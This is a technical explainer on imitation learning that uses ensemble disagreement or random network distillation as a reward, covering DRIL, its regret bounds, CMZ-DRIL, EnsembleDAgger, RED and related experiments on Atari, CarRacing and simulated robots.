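4. Let the learner act in the environment. Pay it +1 for each step where the variance is at most $q$ and −1 for each step where it is higher. Update the learner with one step of PPO or a similar algorithm to increase this reward.
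5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The variance in steps 2 and 4 is the variance across members of $\pi_i(a \mid s)$, the probability that member $i$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the learner moves left in a familiar state, and the members give that action probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, a variance of 0.0002. In an unfamiliar state, they might give the same action probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, a variance of 0.092. With a threshold of 0.01, the learner receives +1 in the first state and −1 in the second.

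About 2% of the expert's own steps lie above the threshold by construction, so an agent that repeated the demonstrations exactly would average 0.96 per step.

The best-known method for the same setting is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This reward changes as the discriminator trains, which can make learning unstable, whereas DRIL's reward stays fixed.

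### The regret bound

Brantley and colleagues prove a limit on DRIL's regret, which is the extra cost the learner incurs over an episode of $T$ steps compared with the expert. Each step costs between 0 and 1. For behaviour cloning with an average error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, the known limit is

$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

A three-state example from Ross and Bagnell (2010) reaches this limit. The expert starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there. A wrong first action leads to state 2, which no demonstration covers, and a cloned policy may then choose wrongly at every remaining step. State 0 makes up only $1/T$ of the expert's experience, so a policy can err there with probability $\varepsilon T$ and still have an average error of $\varepsilon$. Each wrong start adds $T$ to the regret, so the expected regret is $\varepsilon T^2$. With $T = 500$ and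 $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy starts wrongly half the time, with a regret of 500 each time, so its expected regret is 250.

For DRIL, the limit is

$$\text{regret} \le 3u\kappa\varepsilon T.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The coefficient $\kappa$ (kappa) depends on how well the demonstrations and the ensemble between them deal with every state a policy could reach:

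$$\kappa = \min_U \frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)}, \qquad \alpha(U) = \max_{\pi,\; s \in U} \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}, \qquad \beta(U) = \min_{s \notin U,\; a} \mathrm{Var}_i\left[\pi_i(a \mid s)\right].$$

$U$ is any set of states, $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Then $\alpha$ is the largest ratio of the time any policy could spend in a state inside $U$ to the time the expert spends there, and $\beta$ is the smallest disagreement about any action outside $U$. A small $\kappa$ means that some set $U$ has good expert coverage everywhere inside it and clear disagreement everywhere outside it.

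The proof bounds the learner's mistakes separately inside and outside the boundary. Inside, the learner visits no state more than $\alpha$ times as often as the expert does, so its error rate there is at most $\alpha$ times its cloning error. Outside, it may err at every step, but each step there has a disagreement cost of at least $\beta$, so a learner with a low disagreement cost can't spend much time there. The learner's error rate on the states it visits is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the quantity that DRIL minimises, the cloning error plus the disagreement cost.

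If each member's cloning error is at most $\varepsilon$, the expert scores at most $2\varepsilon$ on that quantity. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score, the learner scores at most $3\varepsilon$, so its error rate is at most $3\kappa\varepsilon$. Each error adds at most $u$ to the learner's expected loss, so errors over $T$ steps add at most $3\kappa\varepsilon uT$.

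In the three-state example, let $U$ contain states 0 and 1. No policy can spend more time in either than the expert does, so $\alpha$ is at most 1. The demonstrations contain nothing about state 2. If the members are random draws from all the policies that remain plausible, the probability each gives to an action there is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/12. So $\kappa$ is at most about 12. An expert who takes over makes no further mistakes, so $u = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two limits are:

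| Steps per episode | Cloning, $\varepsilon T^2$ | DRIL, $36\varepsilon T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 250 | 18 |

DRIL has the lower limit for episodes longer than 36 steps. The comparison is slightly inexact because $\varepsilon$ is the error on the expert's states in one column and also the accuracy of the training procedure in the other.

Brantley and colleagues simulated this example 500 times for episodes of up to 500 steps. Cloning did well on average, but some runs had very high regret, especially with few demonstrations. DRIL's regret was low in every run and hardly grew with episode length, even with one demonstration. The five ensemble members in this test were true random draws from the plausible policies, unlike neural networks trained in the ordinary way.

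### One state can void the guarantee

Suppose some policy can reach a state $x$ that the expert never visits, and all the members give the same probability to some action there. If $U$ contains $x$, $\alpha(U)$ is infinite because it divides by the expert's zero share of time in $x$. If $U$ excludes $x$, $\beta(U)$ is zero. The ratio is infinite for every $U$, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

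This is false agreement if the members are wrong, but they can also be right. Because $\beta$ is a minimum over actions, $\kappa$ is infinite whenever the members all correctly give zero probability to one absurd action, even if they disagree about the rest. Neural networks rarely output identical probabilities, but a variance of one in a million at such a state still makes $\kappa$ at least a million.

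The coefficient $\kappa$ also grows with the number of actions. Suppose the members' predictions in an undemonstrated state are spread evenly over all possible probability distributions over actions. The variance for each action is then 1/12 with two actions but about 0.0028 with 18, the full set of joystick commands in Atari games. This raises $\kappa$ from 12 to about 360, so DRIL's limit falls below cloning's only for episodes longer than about 1,100 steps.

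The theorem therefore explains how DRIL can succeed, but it can't guarantee success in a particular environment. It also applies only to discrete actions and to the raw variance used as a cost, whereas most of the experiments use the reward of +1 or −1.

### How quickly cloning's errors really grow

DRIL's theoretical advantage also depends on cloning being as bad as $\varepsilon T^2$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that its dependence on the length of the episode can be much milder. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. This is also the standard loss for training language models. With $n$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert, they prove that

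$$\text{regret} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the most reward an episode can contain, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and regret grows in proportion to $T$. If the total reward per episode has a fixed cap, regret does not grow with $T$ at all.

The three-state example shows why this doesn't contradict the quadratic limit. Regret there is $\varepsilon T^2$, which grows quadratically only if $\varepsilon$ stays the same as episodes get longer. That requires the probability of an error on the first step, $\varepsilon T$, to keep rising. But every demonstration shows the first step once, regardless of length. After $n$ demonstrations, a sensible learner should get the first step wrong with probability roughly $1/n$, giving regret of about $T/n$. Foster and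 colleagues generalise this by counting the episodes in which the learner ever departs from the expert, rather than the number of wrong steps.

Their result requires that some policy in the learner's class matches the expert and that one set of parameters covers all time steps, as in nearly all practical imitation learning. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the expert chooses actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. Where the milder limit holds, no method can improve on linear growth in general, even by asking the expert questions during training, so DRIL's linear limit is not an advantage in itself.

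Foster and colleagues' argument requires the learner to reproduce the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is not feasible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger in $T$ than its error on the demonstrations. This holds even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances to the system die out by themselves.

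Their proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. The expert for each system stabilises that system but not the other. A learner that copies the demonstrations accurately must destabilise one of the two, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually kept the system closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies did.

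Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem shrinks when a policy commits to several actions at a time (action chunking, in robotics) or when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. The negative result applies only to methods that learn from demonstrations alone. DRIL also trains in the environment, so it could in principle avoid the exponential growth.

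Taken together, these results suggest that DRIL should help most with continuous actions. In Brantley and colleagues' experiments, it helped most with discrete ones.

### Why the learner keeps cloning

Low disagreement shows that the demonstrations cover a state, but not which of the demonstrated actions is best. Brantley and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in state 1 and earns reward only in state 3. The expert moves right, except in state 2, where it goes back 10% of the time.

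With enough data, the members all predict that the expert goes back with a probability of 0.1, so their disagreement is close to zero for both actions. A policy that always goes back from state 2 cycles between states 1 and 2 forever and never earns anything. Its disagreement cost is still as low as that of a policy that goes back 20% of the time and soon reaches state 3. The cloning term separates the two policies because their probabilities of going back from state 2 differ from the expert's by 0.9 and 0.1.

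If the demonstrations contain only ten visits to state 2, resampling them gives the members' estimates a variance of about $0.1 \times 0.9/10 = 0.009$. With so little data, the members disagree somewhat even though the expert visited the state, because the expert's own behaviour varied there. Setting the threshold from the demonstrations allows for some of this disagreement.

Brantley and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in three Atari games, with three demonstrations each:

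| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2,033.4 |
| DRIL with dropout instead of an ensemble | 581.4 | 205.4 | 2,124.5 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as a cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1,265.5 |
| DRIL without cloning updates | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

Neither part works well alone. Without cloning updates, the agent did worse than plain cloning in Space Invaders and BeamRider. In Breakout it did much better than plain cloning, but reached only about a quarter of the full method's score.

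Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble in two of the three games. Its weakness in exploration matters less here, because an imitator only has to rank states against a fixed set of demonstrations.

The raw variance did worse than the clipped reward in all three games. Brantley and colleagues suggest this is because a variance is never negative. An agent penalized at every step can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early, for example by losing the game.

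Clipping may replace this bias with the opposite one. An agent that receives +1 at almost every step gets more reward by making the episode last, and in Breakout an episode lasts as long as the player keeps returning the ball. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) cites earlier findings that a constant reward can outperform some learned ones, depending on the environment. The ablations did not combine a constant +1 with cloning, so it isn't clear how much of the Breakout score comes from disagreement and how much from a reward for staying in play.

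### Atari games and simulated robots

The full Atari experiment covered six games, with 1 to 20 demonstrations and four training runs per setting. Brantley and colleagues tuned DRIL on Space Invaders and kept the same hyperparameters for the other games. DRIL beat cloning in most games and for most demonstration counts, often by a wide margin, and in many cases it matched the expert with only a few demonstrations. Brantley and colleagues also searched over GAIL's hyperparameters but could not get it to work from images.

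The gains were much smaller on six continuous-control tasks, such as making simulated robots walk. Cloning matched the expert on several tasks with as few as three demonstrations. DRIL did about as well as cloning on most tasks and better on one, a two-legged walker, with five or fewer demonstrations. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two tasks and worse on two others.

This is consistent with the theory, which describes how errors grow in the worst case, not their size in a particular task. The Atari policies had to learn from images, and three recorded games teach only part of what a policy needs to know about them. The robot policies received a short list of numbers, such as joint positions, so a few demonstrations covered more of what they needed. The number of demonstrations relative to the difficulty of the input seems to predict DRIL's benefit better than the type of action does.

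### Learning to race from images

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested image inputs with continuous actions, a combination that Brantley and colleagues had left out. They used CarRacing, a game where the player sees a track from above and controls steering, throttle and brake. The car earns points for each new piece of track and loses a little with every frame. An average score above 900 counts as solving the game.

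They first checked their implementation on two of the original tasks. With one demonstration, DRIL raised the score from 5 to 355 in Breakout and from 194 to 257 in a lunar-landing task with continuous actions. With 20 demonstrations of the landing task, cloning scored 232 and DRIL 228.

In CarRacing, they varied how the policies sample actions. A Gaussian policy can produce a steering command outside the valid range, which the program clips to the nearest limit. A beta policy, which samples from a beta distribution, produces only valid commands. They trained one expert of each kind, so one set of demonstrations contains clipped actions and the other contains actions that never needed clipping. The learner could also be either kind, but the ensemble always consisted of five Gaussian policies.

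The learner started as a cloned policy and trained with DRIL for about 3 million steps. Petrazzini and Antonelo kept two versions of it, the final one and the one from the point in training where the average score over the last ten races peaked. They tested each on 100 new tracks. The table compares the better of the two learners at each stage, with policies sampling their actions at random:

| Demonstrations | Best cloned policy | Best DRIL checkpoint | Change | Same DRIL run at the end |
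|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clipped | 216 | 348 | +61% | 143 |
| 20 clipped | 758 | 802 | +6% | 218 |
| 1 bounded | 161 | 341 | +112% | 184 |
| 20 bounded | 794 | 738 | −7% | 267 |

DRIL's peak gains were large with one demonstration, although all four of those policies still drove badly. The 112% gain somewhat overstates the improvement. A cloned Gaussian policy that always took its average action, instead of sampling, scored 194 with one bounded demonstration, and DRIL's gain over that policy is 76%. With 20 demonstrations, both differences are within about one and a half standard errors, based on how much scores varied between tracks.

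These comparisons also depend on the true task score, which Petrazzini and Antonelo used to choose the best checkpoint. Someone who uses DRIL because the task has no reward function would not have that score and would naturally use the final policy, but by then the learner had collapsed. The run that peaked at 802 ended at 218, far below the best cloned policy's 758. If policies may act by either sampling or taking their average action, the best final DRIL policy beat the best cloned one in only one of the four settings, by 202 to 194.

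Each setting had only one training run. The 100 test races show how much one trained policy's score varies between tracks, but not whether a second training run would give a similar policy. The collapse is more convincing than the individual gains because the sampled scores fell from peak to end in all eight runs.

Part of the explanation may be that the reward barely distinguished good actions from bad ones. With the beta learner, disagreement rarely crossed the threshold, so the reward stayed near +1 even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. PPO's updates still moved the policy away from its cloned starting point.

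The way DRIL measures disagreement for continuous actions may contribute. Petrazzini and Antonelo compute

$$u(s,a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a,$$

where $a$ is the learner's action and $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance of the five members' predicted actions. The result depends on the size of the learner's action as well as on how far the members differ. If the members' steering predictions have a variance of 0.04, a full turn of the wheel ($a = 1$) gives 0.04, and a slight turn ($a = 0.1$) gives 0.0004. A car that neither steers nor accelerates has a disagreement of exactly zero and earns +1 in any state, however unfamiliar. The variance of the predicted actions themselves, without the learner's action in the formula, would not have this flaw.

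An uninformative reward can't fully explain the collapse, because the Gaussian learners collapsed too, and their disagreement did sometimes cross the threshold. Petrazzini and Antonelo also tried changing the reward, adding ensemble members and widening the networks, but none of these prevented the collapse. They suggest several other possible causes, including the balance between cloning and PPO updates, but don't isolate one. Until the cause is known, it makes sense to stop DRIL early and compare the result with the cloned policy it started from, using a few supervised trials if the task has no score.

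### A reward that averages zero

Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, address both the threshold and the biases about episode length. When they tried a reward that was always negative on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the agent quickly drove out of bounds to stop the penalties. A reward that is usually positive can instead lead an agent to prolong episodes. Their solution is to compare disagreement with its own recent average:

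$$r_i = -\alpha\,(u_i - \bar u_i), \qquad \bar u_{i+1} = \gamma \bar u_i + (1-\gamma)\,u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the standard deviation of the members' actions at step $i$, $\bar u_i$ is its running average, $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the average is 0.10, a disagreement of 0.07 gives a reward of +0.3 and a disagreement of 0.15 gives −0.5. The reward is continuous, so a small drop in disagreement raises it slightly, whereas DRIL's reward changes only when disagreement crosses the threshold.

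The second equation also fixes the total. Each step changes the running average by $(1-\gamma)(u_i - \bar u_i)$, so the rewards over any stretch, without discounting, add up to

$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,(\bar u_{\text{end}} - \bar u_{\text{start}}) = -1{,}000\,(\bar u_{\text{end}} - \bar u_{\text{start}}).$$

A constant level of disagreement therefore adds almost nothing to the reward once the average has caught up with it. This removes most of the incentive to shorten or prolong episodes, but it also means that the penalty for staying in unfamiliar places fades. If disagreement jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there, the penalty is 4 at first, about 1.5 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 500, whereas DRIL's penalty would stay at 1 per step.

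Ford and colleagues ran five trials with one demonstration of about 1,000 steps for each of two simulated robots:

| Method | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 708 | 704 |
| DRIL reward | 277 | 244 |
| CMZ-DRIL | 1,690 | 1,140 |

CMZ-DRIL also beat cloning in a navigation task, and across Ford and colleagues' experiments it closed about half of the gap between training without an extra reward and training on the true one. The comparison with DRIL is less certain because they took its threshold settings from the original paper instead of tuning them for these robots. DRIL did much worse than cloning on these robots, while Brantley and colleagues had found the two about equal on similar ones. Even so, a method that needs no threshold is more practical when there is no task score to tune one with.

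### An independent comparison

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who proposed them, who used their own experts and chose their own reinforcement-learning algorithms. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank reimplemented six imitation methods, including DRIL and GAIL, and gave each the same tuning budget. All six used the same public demonstrations from simulated robots and trained with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and so needs fewer steps than PPO.

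In the revised version of the study, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank found that GAIL, with improvements made since its publication, did consistently well across different numbers of demonstrations. A simpler method, AdRIL, did about as well with more demonstrations, and plain cloning was also competitive when demonstrations were plentiful. DRIL was not among the methods they recommended.

This weakens the case for choosing DRIL over GAIL on robots whose input is a short list of numbers, where DRIL's original gains were already small. The comparison left out image-based games, where DRIL did best and GAIL failed. It also changed DRIL, which originally trained only on fresh experience. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank also explain that cloning can look worse in some papers because the researchers keep only a sample of the steps in each demonstration. Cloning does better when it can use every step,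 and keeping them all adds little effort once the demonstration has been recorded.

Random Expert Distillation, another of the six, replaces the ensemble with the prediction error of a single network.

### Asking the expert instead

If the expert is still available, the learner can use disagreement to decide when to ask for help. The standard method in this setting is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reaches with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time, and letting a half-trained policy control a real machine can be dangerous.

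Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use disagreement to reduce the danger. At each step, the learner may act only if the average of the members' actions is close to the expert's action and their variance is below a threshold. Otherwise the expert acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses this method as its baseline, notes that having the expert provide an action at every step avoids the delay of a person deciding when to step in.

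The variance condition matters because a learner can match the expert by accident. Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone on a simulated pendulum, adjusting both to let the learner act in the same share of states. The variance condition let the learner act near states the expert had labelled, while the condition on distance from the expert's action also let it act in scattered, often dangerous, states where the two actions happened to coincide. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced better learners for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert.

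The method assumes that unfamiliar states are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails where the expert must often pass close to danger, as a driver does on a narrow mountain road. The ensemble members will agree there because the demonstrations cover the road well, but a small error could still be disastrous.

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement to save the expert's time. After each practice run, the expert labels only the states with the highest variance, estimated with dropout. In CarRacing, all five training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap when the expert labelled the top 20% of states, compared with two of five when the 20% were chosen at random. At 40%, random choice also succeeded in all five runs. On a simulated running robot, labelling 10% of the states was enough to match DAgger,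 though neither method matched the expert.

They also started one run without demonstrations and built a dataset only from states where the predictions disagreed. After about 50 rounds it contained 746 labelled states, fewer than the 1,139 in their usual starting set, and a policy trained once on it could drive the track. But 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways. Haridas and colleagues suspect that the predictions agreed on the wrong action, because they had sometimes seen confident predictions that were wrong. The learner gets no label for a state where the predictions agree, so it makes the same mistake in the next round.

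## Estimating the expert's support from prediction error

DRIL trains five cloned policies to estimate whether the demonstrations cover a state. Random network distillation can make a similar estimate with one trained network. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) developed the method as an exploration bonus. Imitation researchers later reversed the bonus so that the agent seeks familiar states instead of new ones.

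### Copying a random network

The method trains a predictor network to match the outputs of a fixed, random target network, which turns each input into a list of numbers. The predictor's squared error is small on inputs like its training data and usually larger elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of 0s and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error was lower when the mixture contained more examples of that digit. In principle, training could produce a perfect copy of the target, which would have zero error even on novel inputs, but ordinary gradient-based training did not do this.

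A dynamics model's error can stay high because outcomes are random or because the model is too simple. Neither problem affects this method, because the target always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor can have the same architecture as the target. The remaining error comes from a lack of data or from imperfect training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given the distillation bonus scored 8,152 points, while a similar agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400.

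A frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so if the inputs vary too little, its outputs barely differ and carry little information about them. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to the range −5 to 5.

### Random Expert Distillation

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation* (RED), train the predictor on an expert's demonstrations instead of the agent's own experience:

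1. Create a target network $f$ with random weights. It takes a state and an action and outputs $K$ numbers.
2. Train a predictor $\hat f$ to match it on the state-action pairs in the demonstrations, then freeze the predictor.
3. Define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = \exp\!\left(-\sigma\,\lVert \hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\rVert^2\right),$$

with $\sigma$ chosen so that most demonstrated pairs earn close to 1.

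4. Train a policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

With $\sigma = 10$, a squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.90, and a squared error of 0.5 gives 0.007. As in DRIL, the reward stays fixed while the policy trains.

Ideally, this reward would be 1 inside the expert's support and 0 outside it. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and there are only a few possible actions, an agent can find that action by trial and error. With continuous actions, the agent would almost never choose exactly the right one, and every near miss would earn 0, whereas the exponential gives near misses partial credit.

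*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) applies the same idea to pairs of consecutive states, so the demonstrations don't need to include actions. It uses the prediction error to label steps in an existing dataset. A policy then learns from that dataset without acting in the environment.

### The kernel argument

RED is based on an older way of estimating support. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of two vectors, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The vectors for the expert's state-action pairs span a subspace. For suitable kernels, a pair is in the expert's support exactly when its vector lies in that subspace.

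To test a new pair, one can therefore remove the part of its vector that lies in the subspace and measure what is left over. With a finite set of demonstrations, the squared length of the leftover is

$$\lVert \phi(x) - P\phi(x)\rVert^2 = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x,$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace, $k_x$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each demonstrated pair, and $K$ contains the similarities among those pairs. In practice, the method keeps only the main directions of $K$, because small ones make the inverse unstable. If the number of directions grows with the number of demonstrations, the estimated support converges to the true one.

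The formula has the same form as the variance of an infinite ensemble in Contextual Similarity Distillation, so estimating support with a kernel is closely related to measuring disagreement among wide networks.

Random targets provide another way to estimate the length of the leftover vector. If the predictor fits the demonstrations as well as the kernel allows, its error on a new pair is the inner product of the random target and the leftover. Suppose the demonstrations span the first two of three dimensions and the leftover is (0, 0, 0.8). The target (0.5, −1, 0) gives an error of 0, so the pair looks familiar although it is outside the support. The target (0.2, 0.3, −1.1) gives an error of −0.88, which shows that the pair is outside the support.

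Averaging the squared errors of several targets makes such misses less likely. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared error for one target falls below a tenth of its expected value about 25% of the time, while the average over five targets does so about 0.8% of the time. In RED, the $K$ outputs of the target network serve as the separate targets.

The average estimates the squared length correctly only if the random functions vary equally in all directions. Wang and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to sample neural networks this way, so RED lacks the kernel method's guarantee. If random networks rarely vary in the direction of a pair's leftover, the error can stay small no matter how many targets there are.

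As a possible fix, Zanger, Wu and colleagues replace the target with a random weighted sum of the predictor's initial gradients (how its output responds to changes in each weight), excluding those of the last layer. For infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error then equals the formula above, with the neural tangent kernel as $k$. This would recover the kernel method's test if the neural tangent kernel is suitable, but networks of ordinary width may behave differently.

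### Four demonstrations, or one

Wang and colleagues tested RED on five simulated robots with four demonstrations each. The baselines were GAIL and a moment-matching method, which uses a kernel to compare the learner's state-action pairs with the expert's. They also tried replacing the random target with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

| Robot | GAIL | Moment matching | Autoencoder | RED |
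|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,309 | 3,478 | 3,626 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 | 3,464 | 3,381 | 3,072 |
| Reacher | −32.4 | −11.9 | −10.9 | −10.4 |
| Walker2d | 4,878 | 2,967 | 4,098 | 4,481 |
| Ant | 3,187 | – | 3,779 | 3,553 |

RED roughly matched or beat GAIL on three robots, but was somewhat worse on Walker2d and 32% worse on HalfCheetah. Its results were much more consistent. On Walker2d, the standard deviation across test runs was 21 for RED and 2,848 for GAIL.

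On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED worked well only when it started from a cloned policy, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward gives the agent more incentive to explore. They did not report the cloned policies' scores, so it is unclear how much RED improved on them.

RED's clearest advantage was in a driving simulator with one human demonstration. The car had to avoid randomly placed obstacles on a straight, three-lane track, using 20 laser distance readings and four other numbers. All methods started from a cloned policy. The table shows the distance driven without a collision over five runs:

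| Method | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |
| Cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| Moment matching | 2,024 | 3,624 |
| Autoencoder | 4,378 | 7,485 |
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| Human expert (whole track) | 7,485 | 7,485 |

Wang and colleagues saw GAIL repeatedly lose the ability to avoid an obstacle after its discriminator changed. RED's fixed reward was close to zero in collisions and near-collisions, which look unlike anything in the demonstration. However, only RED and the autoencoder received a penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's support, which may explain some of their advantage.

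### What the expert did, but not how often

An action belongs to the support whether the expert takes it 90% of the time or 1%. If the expert sometimes takes every action in every state, the ideal support reward is 1 everywhere and gives the agent nothing to learn from. In the four-state chain used to explain DRIL, where the expert steps back 10% of the time, this reward would be the same for stepping back as for moving on. DRIL compensates with cloning updates, which RED lacks.

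Wang and colleagues reply that unlimited data would make cloning sufficient anyway. With limited data, the reward varies somewhat because the predictor's error is lower on common state-action pairs than on rare ones. But an agent that maximises this reward will favour the most common pairs instead of reproducing the expert's mixture of behaviour.

Limited data causes a different problem when the demonstrations have gaps. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. RED scored 1,057 on Hopper and about zero on HalfCheetah, while GAIL scored 3,827 and 4,605.

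RED also rewards the agent for staying in familiar states, whether or not it makes progress. This may make HalfCheetah especially difficult. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a fall ends the episode, so any steady positive reward encourages the policy to stay upright. HalfCheetah's episodes continue after a fall, which removes that incentive.

### Weighting an adversarial reward by support

The 2020 paper combines RED's reward with GAIL's by multiplying them:

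$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{RED}}(s,a)\,\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr).$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. For an ideal discriminator,

$$1 - D(s,a) = \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a) + p_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how often the expert and the learner produce the pair.

The adversarial reward accounts for how often the expert takes each action, which support alone does not. Suppose the learner always steps back in a state where the expert does so 10% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. The adversarial reward is then 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, for stepping back and 1 for moving on. Once the learner matches the expert's frequencies, the reward for both actions is 0.5.

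The discriminator's output can be unreliable where there are few demonstrations. RED's factor is close to zero outside the estimated support, so it suppresses the adversarial reward there. Inside the support, the factor is close to 1 and leaves the adversarial reward nearly unchanged. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them would not have this effect, because a mistakenly high value from either one would still give the agent a high reward. In preliminary tests, adding them worked noticeably worse.

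Wang and colleagues also prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the product identifies pairs outside the support at least as quickly as the better of its two parts. They say this shows that the method is at least as efficient as GAIL, but the proof concerns the size of the reward, not the performance of the resulting policy.

They tested the method with the thinned demonstrations, using 80 demonstrations for Humanoid and four for each other robot. Because the product uses a version of GAIL's reward limited to between 0 and 1, they also tested that version alone. The scores come from the best of five training runs:

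| Robot | RED | GAIL | GAIL, limited reward | Product | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
| Ant | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 | 10,413 |

Support weighting made little difference on the first three robots. On Ant, limiting GAIL's reward raised the score by 2,400, and support weighting added another 763. On Humanoid, it mainly prevented occasional falls, reducing the standard deviation from 1,859 to 52.

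The benefit was larger in a lunar-landing task with ten human demonstrations, modified so that crashes did not end the episode. GAIL's policies sometimes hovered at the landing site to keep collecting reward, and scored 170. The product scored 257, about the same as the human expert's 254, while RED alone scored −39. Policies trained on the product still alternated between landing and partly hovering during training, probably because the reward is never negative.

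### Comparing the learner with its own past behaviour

Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (CDRED), address RED's need for a good starting policy. If a random policy is far from the expert, RED's reward is close to zero for everything it tries. CDRED adds a second predictor, trained on the learner's own experience. With the settings used in the experiments, the reward is

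$$R = -\sigma\,(0.8\, b_E - 0.2\, b_\pi),$$

where $b_E$ measures how unfamiliar a state-action pair is to the expert's predictor and $b_\pi$ how unfamiliar it is to the learner's. The agent pays a cost for differing from the expert and gets a smaller bonus for differing from its own past behaviour. The reward thus combines imitation with the original exploration bonus.

CDRED also estimates how often a pair appeared in training. Both predictors share five random targets, and each training step uses one of them, chosen at random. After $n$ examples of the same pair, the best prediction is the average of $n$ random draws. The variance of that average around the mean of the five targets is proportional to $1/n$, so the prediction's deviation from that mean can be turned into an estimate of $1/n$. This restores some of the frequency information that support alone lacks.

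Finally, CDRED computes its errors on the compressed states of a world model, which trains alongside the reward. Li and colleagues tested it on six robot-arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 27% |
| IQ-MPC (adversarial, with a world model) | 35% |
| IQ-Learn (without a world model) | 68% |
| CDRED | 93% |

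In tests on two tasks, five demonstrations were enough to reach expert performance. Using both the expert's and the learner's predictors sped up learning on simple tasks and improved results on complex ones. On six other control tasks, mostly locomotion, CDRED matched IQ-MPC on three and was more stable on the rest.

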